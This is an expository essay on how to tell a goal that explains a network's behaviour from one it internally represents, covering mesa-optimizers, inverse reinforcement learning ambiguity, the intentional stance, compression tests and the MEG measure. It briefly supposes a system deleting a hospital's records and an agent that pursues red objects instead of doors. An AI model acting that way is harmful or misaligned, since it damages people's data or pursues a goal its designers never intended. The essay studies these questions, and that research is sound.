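# Descriptive and Causally Operative Objectives in Trained Neural Networks

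## Two meanings of a network's objective

The "objective" of a trained neural network can mean a goal that an observer ascribes to the network because that goal accounts for its behaviour, or a goal that the network represents internally and whose representation helps determine what the network does. Often a network has an objective in both senses and the two match. But two networks can behave identically on every input while only one of them contains anything that corresponds to the goal. "This network's goal is to reach the exit" is then true of both networks in the first sense, but of only one in the second.

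Philosophers, economists and psychologists ascribed goals to people and animals long before anyone built a neural network. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

### Policies, training and run time

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a picture of a maze and the output a move, or the input might encode a stretch of text and the output the next word. Each hidden unit between the input and output multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number called its activation. Changing the weights can change the output for the same input.

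A network's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to the actions it takes, or to their probabilities. If there are few possible observations, one can write the whole policy as a table of observations and actions. The table doesn't show how the network computes an action from an observation, and most of the difficulty in attributing goals comes from that omission.

Programmers choose a *training objective*, a formula for scoring the network's outputs, and an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. The score may be a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, a number that follows an action, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. *Reward is not the optimization target* compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent, and warns against treating it as what the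 agent values.

*Run time* is when the trained network computes an action, as opposed to when training adjusts its weights. The training objective usually plays no part at run time. A network that learned chess from a reward for winning will choose the same moves when no reward is given. The training objective therefore helps explain how the network got its weights, but knowing it is not enough to tell what goal the network now represents, or whether it represents one at all.

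### The behavioural objective and the mesa-objective

The distinction as AI safety researchers now use it comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examines trained networks that themselves carry out optimisation. It defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The training algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible weights. A trained network could also qualify, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and selecting the plan with the best predicted result. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". It calls the network's selection criterion the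 *mesa-objective* and the training objective the *base objective*.

A thing can bring about an outcome very reliably without running a search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. The optimizer is the human designer, who searched through possible objects for one that would hold the water in.

They use a different term, the *behavioural objective*, for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. The idea of a perfect version comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who used it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*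 to describe the gap between the reward that trained an agent and the reward one would infer from watching it. The perfect version is an idealisation, since actual procedures have to assume something about how behaviour reflects reward.

Even the bottle cap has a behavioural objective of sorts. One can always write a function that returns 1 if the cap does what it actually does and 0 otherwise, and the cap always maximises that function. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is uninteresting, but it shows how little a system needs in order to have a behavioural objective.

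Two slightly broader terms are more useful than theirs for networks whose workings nobody fully understands. A *descriptive objective* is one that an observer attributes to a policy because it accounts for the policy's behaviour. It is close to the behavioural objective but does not require perfect inference. A *causally operative objective* is one that the network represents and that, through this representation, helps determine the network's actions. Both conditions are necessary. If a hidden unit carries information about a goal but no later unit uses that information, the objective is not causally operative.

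A mesa-objective is a causally operative objective, but the broader term does not require search. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also uses a wider definition, under which a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition covers goals represented implicitly in a single network's weights and activations, as well as reward models that the designers built in as separate parts.

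OpenAI Five, a set of networks that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, may show how far the two kinds of objective can differ in a real system. Its behavioural objective was clearly to win the game. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger guessed that the networks nevertheless had no very coherent internal objective and were mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected because together they won games. He said this was only a guess, but the quality of the play doesn't rule it out. Showing that the networks represented winning and acted on that representation would require another kind of evidence.

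### Two networks on a lamp track

A toy example shows the difference precisely. An agent stands in cell *p* of a track of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a lamp stands in cell *t*. The agent observes both numbers, then steps right (+1), steps left (−1), or stays put (0). Training rewarded it for stepping towards the lamp and for staying put once there.

One network that earns full reward, the *planner*, stores *t* in a hidden unit, subtracts *p*, and outputs the sign of the difference. With the agent in cell 1 and the lamp in cell 4, the hidden unit holds 4, the difference is 3, and the output is +1.

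Another is the *lookup network*. It has 25 hidden units, one for each pair (*p*, *t*), and each unit has a stored action. On the same input, the unit for (1, 4) switches on, the other 24 stay off, and the network outputs that unit's action, which is again +1. Ten of the stored actions are steps right, ten are steps left, and five are to stay put.

The two networks have the same policy, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them on the five-cell track. They could have had the same training objective, and the descriptive objective "reach the lamp" fits both perfectly. Internally, the planner has a part that represents the lamp's location regardless of the agent's position, and its action depends on that part. The lookup network has no such part, only 25 separate responses that happen to be consistent with one another. It is a tabular model, which means it learns the output for every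 input independently. Hubinger and colleagues say such models can never be mesa-optimizers.

Strictly speaking, the planner is not a mesa-optimizer either, because it computes a sign without comparing alternatives. One could also object that a stored location is not yet an objective, since a number in a hidden unit does not make it better to be near the lamp than far from it. The planner is still a much better candidate than its twin for having a causally operative objective.

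### What each kind of definition is good for

"Descriptive objective" is defined behaviourally, by what a system does, while "causally operative objective" is defined mechanistically, by how the system does it. Many ordinary words can be defined either way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from the AI Alignment Forum, gives honesty as an example. A person is behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if they value telling it.

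Behavioural definitions are easier to apply because an observer can check them without examining the system's internals, and can use them even while misunderstanding the mechanism. They are also the right choice when people care about the behaviour itself. For example, a system that deletes a hospital's records has done the damage regardless of what it represented at the time.

A correct mechanistic definition is harder to establish than a behavioural one, but it supports more inferences. Fever, for example, can be defined behaviourally as a high body temperature, which anyone with a thermometer can detect, or mechanistically as a rise in the temperature that the brain regulates the body towards. Heatstroke raises body temperature without raising this regulated temperature, so drugs that reduce fever by lowering it do not help. A doctor who had only the behavioural definition would class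 heatstroke as fever and expect the same drugs to treat both.

Hubinger gave a further reason in the AXRP interview. He said that defining optimisation behaviourally makes it hard to estimate how often training will produce optimizers, though he did not think such a definition was a mistake. The intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, leads to a definition of this kind. Many different networks behave equally well in training, and which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, the procedure's built-in leanings towards some internal structures over others. To reason about those biases, one has to say what the structure is.

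Inspecting a system's internals can also mislead. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" that, because of bad programming, actually minimises. The program finds the shortest path, but a reader who saw only the names would conclude that it finds the longest. The units of a neural network have no names, so anyone who says that a certain unit represents the goal has chosen that label and has to justify it.

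Behaviour is also ambiguous in practice, not only between artificial twins. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small text mazes to a goal square. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This behaviour could equally reflect a weak goal of collecting keys or a lapse in competence when a distracting symbol is nearby. The ambiguity is part of Arghal and colleagues' case for examining a model's activations as well as its actions.

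### Why the answer matters

The two networks can behave differently in new situations. If the lamp track is lengthened to ten cells, with the agent in cell 3 and the lamp in cell 8, subtraction still moves the agent right, provided the planner's hidden unit can hold the number 8. The lookup network has no unit for that pair of positions, so no unit activates and the agent stands still. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" describe its training behaviour equally well. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

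The second consequence is that the two networks respond differently to editing and retraining. An engineer can send the planner to cell 0, wherever the lamp is, by holding one hidden unit at zero. Getting the same behaviour from the lookup network requires rewriting 14 of its 25 stored actions. If training resumes with the lamp always in cell 4, it can change at most five of the lookup network's stored actions, but it may shift the planner's behaviour in every case, because every case depends on the same hidden unit. Something like the planner edit is possible in a real network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports steering a network without retraining it by retargeting its internal goal representations, although these were redundant and distributed rather than confined to one unit.

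Mistaking the cause of a network's bad behaviour can lead to a fix that makes it worse. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts outcomes and one that scores the predictions. If the policy behaves badly because its predictions are poor, improving them should help. If the scoring is at fault, better predictions may do harm, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

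Not everyone accepts that there is a fact about what a network's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both behavioural and mechanistic approaches and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is granularity, since it is hard to distinguish a system whose goal is to win a tennis match from one whose goal is to win it by a certain margin. This makes it difficult to name a network's goal precisely, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that the planner and the lookup network differ and that editing them reveals the difference.

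Researchers have proposed several criteria for telling when a network has an objective in the stronger sense:

- *Compression*: the objective should predict the behaviour more economically than a list of the actions would.
- *Counterfactual behaviour*: when the observer moves the target or blocks the usual route, the actions should change in the way the objective requires.
- *Internal representation*: some part of the network's activations should carry information about the goal.
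- *Causal intervention*: changing that part, for instance by putting in the activations from a different input, should change the action to match.
- *Self-report*: a network that produces language should describe its goal correctly when someone asks.

The lamp track shows a limit of this list. Compression, when used to test the policy, and counterfactual behaviour both depend only on what the agent does, so they cannot distinguish the planner from the lookup network on five cells.

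## Why almost any behaviour fits some objective

An observer who knows a network's whole policy, with no gaps or noise in the data, can still fit infinitely many rewards to it, including some that are exact opposites. Even perfect inverse reinforcement learning would therefore not recover one particular reward, although the definition of a behavioural objective seems to imply that it would.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

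Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start with an observer who knows the environment's states, the available actions, and where each action leads. The observer also knows that the observed behaviour is optimal, and has to find a reward that the behaviour maximises. They intended this approach for teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

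A policy's *return* from a state is the sum of the rewards it will collect from there on, with a reward *k* steps into the future multiplied by γ^*k*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher return from any state.

Ng and Russell first characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, goes through the proof. In every state, the policy's action must lead to states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to, where a state's value is the policy's return from it. For a fixed policy, each value is a weighted sum of the rewards in individual states, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities. If two reward functions satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive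 multiple of either. A constant reward function always satisfies them because it makes all states equally valuable, so there are always infinitely many solutions.

### Three rewards for one policy

On the lamp track, the planner and the lookup network have the same policy, which is to step towards the lamp and then stay there. In this example, γ is 0.9, the agent starts in cell 1, and the lamp is in cell 4.

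An obvious candidate is a *lamp reward* of 1 for every step that ends in the lamp's cell. The lamp policy is optimal for this reward. An agent that walks straight to the lamp arrives on its third step and then stays, so its return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. Waiting for one step first reduces the return to 7.29, and starting with a step to the left reduces it to 6.56.

The lamp policy is also optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so all of them are optimal, including one that runs away from the lamp. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly and says the reward should separate desired policies from undesired ones. That requirement is reasonable, but it does not come from the behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide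 margin.

The third reward looks nothing like the lamp reward, yet it isn't degenerate in the way that zero is. *Potential shaping* turns a reward *R* into a new reward *R*′ by the formula

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state, and Φ a function, called the potential, that gives each state any number one likes. Suppose that Φ is 4 minus the agent's cell number, so that it is highest at the left end of the track, as far as possible from the lamp. A step right from cell 1 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, while a step left earns 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = +0.6. The table assumes that after its first move the agent walks straight to the lamp and stays there.

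| First move from cell 1 | Return, lamp reward | Return, zero reward | First step alone, shaped reward | Return, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8.10 | 0 | −1.2 | 5.10 |
| Stay | 7.29 | 0 | −0.3 | 4.29 |
| Left | 6.56 | 0 | +0.6 | 3.56 |

The shaped reward punishes the first step towards the lamp and rewards a step away from it, but stepping right still gives the highest return. The agent loses on leaving a cell whatever potential it gained by entering. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is 3 here, so every return falls by 3 and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment of this kind. Engineers use it to give an agent hints during training.

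### What different kinds of behaviour leave open

How much ambiguity remains depends on what the observer can see. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) classifies data sources by which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, even with an infinite supply of it.

An optimal policy constrains the reward least. We can assign any value to each state, then give the policy's own action in that state exactly the reward that makes the values add up. Every other action gets less than the reward that would make them add up for that action. The policy is optimal for any reward function built this way. If all the values are zero, the reward is 0 for each move the lamp policy makes and −1, or −1,000, for any other move. Skalse and colleagues prove that these *optimality-preserving transformations* account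 for all the remaining ambiguity about the reward, provided that the policy takes every optimal action at least some of the time. On the lamp track, that condition would rule out the zero reward, under which all three moves are optimal and such a policy would sometimes make each of them. But an observer who sees a network always step right cannot tell whether the condition holds, because the network may always be making just one of several equally good moves.

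An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues consider a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*A*). *A* is the action's advantage, meaning how its return compares with the best available, and β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. If β is 1, an agent in cell 1 under the lamp reward steps right about 60% of the time, stays 27% of the time and steps left 13% of the time. Under the zero reward, it takes each action a third of the time, so the two rewards are now easy to tell apart. The shaped reward gives the same percentages as the lamp reward, because shaping doesn't change the differences between the actions' returns.

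Even with infinite data from an agent of this kind, an observer therefore cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The same is true of rewards that differ only by what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which is any change that preserves the average reward for each action in each state. On the lamp track, every move has a single definite result, so S′-redistribution can only change the reward for transitions that never happen, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 3. All of this assumes that the observer knows the error formula and β. If β is unknown, doubling the reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

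Often the ambiguity is harmless. Someone who only wants a policy that does well in the same environment can use any reward that the optimality-preserving transformations allow, because the same actions are optimal under all of them. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone oils the track, and a step right from cell 1 now slides the agent to cell 3. That transition was impossible before, so the old behaviour fits any reward for it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward inferred from the old behaviour can be essentially unconstrained. The theorem requires rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, and they note that there is less ambiguity with simpler kinds of reward.

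### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

These results assume that the agent is optimal, or that it errs in a way the observer already understands. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer the agent's competence and its goal together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward and *p* is a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

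It can't be done without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy, namely one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial, which it is. The more troubling case concerns pairs that are not trivial at all. For any planner *p*, define an opposite planner −*p*, which does with a reward whatever *p* would do with its negative. Then

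(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

because the two minus signs cancel. On the lamp track, one pair is a perfectly rational agent that gets 1 for being at the lamp. The other is a perfectly anti-rational agent that gets −1 for being there and always picks the worst plan available. Both walk to the lamp and stay. A helpful bystander would bring the lamp closer to the rational agent and carry it away from the other one.

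Watching the agent on more tracks wouldn't help, since the two pairs behave alike on all of them. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity about an optimal agent's reward. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can remove much of that ambiguity by choosing the agent's environments.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing in question. Two minus signs cost a program almost nothing, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one. Some absurd pairs also do very well on this measure:

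- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- that greedy planner and its reward, both negated.

The absurd pairs are all nearly as simple as the simplest planner and reward that fit the policy. Running that planner on that reward produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. A short program can then build each absurd pair out of the policy.

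Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for humans the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to encode all the details of human bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture, and it doesn't obviously apply to simple agents, whose sensible pair can be as short as "Get to the lamp, and be good at it." Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language up to a constant, which may be larger than any difference between descriptions of a policy with only 25 entries. Neither point affects the argument from the minus signs, which doesn't require the agent to be complicated.

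On their account, choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward. No observation could supply this assumption. People must already share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One such assumption would be that agents are more often competent than perverse.

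For a network, the choice between the rational and anti-rational pairs is arguably only a choice of notation. A network that scores every move and picks the highest score does the same job as one that negates the scores and picks the lowest, and an engineer could turn one into the other by flipping some signs. This argument does not extend to the absurd pairs, because a network that contains only a stored policy differs from one that evaluates moves.

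### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the environment as known and infers only the goal. But an agent may act on false beliefs, so a fuller description would attribute beliefs as well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* with a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world that receives the agent's actions and returns observations. On each time step it also emits a signal, hidden from the agent, that means either "success" or "nothing". The agent's attributed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

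The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs the observer attributes to the system. If a system's policy is optimal in some teleo-environment, the observer can consistently describe the system as a rational agent with the beliefs and goal given by that teleo-environment.

Every system fits at least one such description, so fitting one doesn't single out a special class of systems worth calling agents. The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of zero there, so every policy is optimal, as with the zero reward, though this description also attributes beliefs to the system.

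A stricter observer could ask for a description that fits this behaviour and no other. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a description exists for exactly the deterministic systems, those that always respond the same way to the same history of observations and actions. They build a *testing environment* from the policy. Each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do, and after a single deviation the environment turns into doom.

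The policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. The chance of success on a given step does not depend on the move made in that step, so a system that deviates on its first move still has a 3/4 chance of succeeding on that step but no chance afterwards. A system that first deviates on its second move succeeds with probability 15/16. Any system that might deviate has some chance of doing so before its first success, so its overall probability of success is below 1.

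If all policies are allowed, a policy that randomises cannot be the only optimal one. A policy that tosses a coin between two moves is a mixture of two other policies, and its success probability is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the mixture. McGregor and colleagues give an exception in which the agent has no memory. A driver has to turn off at the second of a long series of identical exits but can't remember passing the first. Turning off at each exit with probability 1/2 is uniquely optimal among memoryless policies.

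The lamp agent is deterministic, so it has a testing environment. The observations there are random draws, so under this description the agent believes that its location does not depend on its moves and that one wrong move will end any further chance of success. The lamp appears only as a number in the observations, and reaching it has no value in itself. The description is trivial because the observer had to know the whole policy to write it, and then made that policy the goal.

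In this framework, requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system gathers experience does not rule out trivial descriptions. McGregor and colleagues show that if a policy is optimal in a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after any number of steps is optimal in an updated version of that environment. The update is Bayesian, except that the agent must reason as if it had not yet succeeded, because nothing it does matters if it already has.

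A more demanding approach uses a machine's internal workings to limit what one may attribute to it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows the machine's internal states and how they change. The observer must assign a belief to each state so that, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires. The machine's actions must also be optimal given those beliefs and an attributed goal. But the test requires only consistency, so the beliefs may concern a world that doesn't exist, and even a machine with no outputs may qualify as influencing that world through imaginary actions.

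### How much a good fit is worth

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Some objective is certain to fit a network's behaviour whether the network contains a planner, a lookup table or anything else, so the existence of such an objective is not evidence that the network has an inner goal.

A good fit is stronger evidence if the observer names the objective before looking at the behaviour. The lamp track has 25 situations with three possible moves in each, so there are 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, deterministic policies, and only a handful are optimal under the lamp reward. If someone predicts "it will go to the lamp" and the network does so in all 25 situations, the match is very unlikely to be luck. It is strong evidence that "reach the lamp" is a good descriptive objective, but weak evidence that it is a causally operative one, because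 the lookup network would have passed the same test. To infer the mechanism from the behaviour, the observer needs some further reason to think that training would produce a planner rather than a lookup table.

Some attributions are still better than others. The theorems show only that certain descriptions exist. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their framework provides no way yet to determine which permitted attribution is better or more natural, and they doubt that the trivial ones would often help explain a real agent. On the lamp track, an observer needs all 25 entries of the policy to write down the testing environment, which leaves nothing to predict, whereas someone who guesses "it goes to the lamp" after seeing three moves can get the other 22 right.

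## Predictive compression as a test of an attributed goal

An attributed objective passes a compression test only if stating it, with any exceptions, takes less space than listing the network's actions. "It goes to the lamp" passes, but a description that copies out the whole policy fails because it saves no space.

### Patterns and exceptions

Dennett (1991) proposed a compression test for patterns in general in *Real Patterns*. His example is a printed frame of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending the frame dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. Several of his frames show five black bars overlaid with random noise. If there is little noise, a sender can use a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the bit map. On Dennett's criterion, a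 pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

On the lamp track, a network takes one of three actions in each of 25 situations, so a full list of its actions takes 25 × log₂ 3, or about 39.6 bits. If the network goes to the lamp except in a few situations, each exception takes about 4.6 bits to name the situation and 1 more to say which of the other two actions the network takes. Seven exceptions take about 39.5 bits, so with that many, describing the network as going to the lamp saves almost nothing over the full list.

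Naming the lamp policy "A" and sending that single letter doesn't count as compression. Dennett argues that a code has to cover every frame someone might want to send, and names for all possible frames would be as long as the bit maps.

Attributing a goal to a system can greatly reduce the computation needed to predict what it will do. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. An observer would have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to predict the computer's next move from that rule. The observer could instead assume that the computer is trying to win at chess, and would then only have to find a good move.

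Compression doesn't always favour a single description. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and allows for few. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of the patterns is real. He thinks two people could likewise attribute different beliefs and desires to a third, predict her equally well over the long run, and still disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself.

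### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They watch a system's inputs and outputs and consider two hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that maps the history so far directly to the next output. An *agent* has a utility function and a model of its environment, and usually takes the action with the highest expected utility. Each hypothesis covers many particular devices or agents, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

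P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ᵍ / (*M*ᵍ + *M*ᵈ)

where *M*ᵍ is the weighted average probability that the agents would have produced the observed outputs, and *M*ᵈ is the same average for the devices. This is also a comparison of compression, because an ideal code spends −ln *p* nats on an outcome of probability *p* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The more probable hypothesis makes the behaviour cheaper to transmit.

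They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts with four possible moves in each. The agents know the whole map, want to reach one particular balloon, and make mistakes at an unknown rate.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | Favoured description |
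|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 nats gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent description can still be favoured when the path is quite inefficient. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but a device that sees only one cell ahead would have been even less likely to get there.

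Some of the results depend on what each hypothesis allows. Describing the change of balloons takes only 30.3 nats if agents may switch goals, but 92.1 nats if they may not, which is more than the device description takes. The method also classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals the method could assign.

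The random walk shows why it isn't enough for one description to predict better than the other. The device description was favoured with a probability of 92%, but giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have encoded the walk in 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. Neither description used fewer nats than that, so neither compressed the behaviour, and by Dennett's criterion neither captured a pattern.

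The test also depends on what counts toward a description's complexity. "It wants to win at Go" is short, but turning it into predictions requires a very good Go player. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a planner and a goal. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a device takes to compute its outputs. But the agent hypothesis's planning time is not counted, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

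They say that an "agent" in this sense need not plan. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. The network maps a board position directly to a move, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, so the short description in terms of winning is more attractive. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

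### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In each one, *o* is what the agent observes, *d* is the action it takes and *n* is the number of actions available. E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

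The candidates π′ are the predictions that someone could make from the goal alone. For each achievable level of average utility, the candidate is the most random policy that achieves it (sometimes there are several). Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does by *U*. For a single decision, the candidates are Boltzmann-rational, with action probabilities proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The measure uses whichever β predicts π best.

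In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best candidate also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability of its predictions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

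Guessing left or right at random scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the goal improves the prediction by 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction approaches certainty as β goes to infinity, and the improvement approaches 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

MEG has several properties that bear on the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning:

- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant, does not change the score. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would seem more strongly directed at 2*U* than at *U*, with a predictive score of −0.018 instead of −0.13. Choosing the best β for each utility removes this difference.
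- *Bounds.* The score is zero for a policy that acts uniformly at random. It is highest when the policy always takes the uniquely best action, and the maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions. On the lamp track, that is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, per decision.
- *Zero without causal influence.* If nothing the agent does can affect the utility, the score is zero.
- *Equal scores for pursuit and avoidance.* A mouse that goes away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2.

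The zero reward scores zero for every policy. Potential shaping does not change MEG, so the shaped reward scores the same as the lamp reward. MEG also does not distinguish an agent that wants the lamp from one that wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. This would distinguish cheese-seeking from cheese-avoiding behaviour, but not the two explanations of a mouse that reaches the cheese.

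MEG measures, in nats, how much a goal improves predictions of an agent's actions, but it subtracts nothing for the length of the goal's description. If the observer may choose any utility function over the agent's own actions, one that rewards the agent for doing whatever its policy does gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using utility functions over other variables, such as the state of the environment. They say that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

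"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal in one corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the policy became more random, its score fell towards zero, as expected. Another experiment enlarged the goal area from one square to four and computed an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the area grew, because more policies would have done well by that reward, so doing well was weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-scoring utility function over states stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward for which the policy was optimal. In this case, the goal that best predicted the behaviour was narrower than the goal that had produced it.

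### A mouse without cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test behavioural definitions on three awkward cases. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so they conclude that such a definition would make every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

The mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so its score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that case, so the result does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, because they treat a score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse and an indifferent one may well behave alike in a grid without cheese, so an observer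 who wants to tell them apart should add some.

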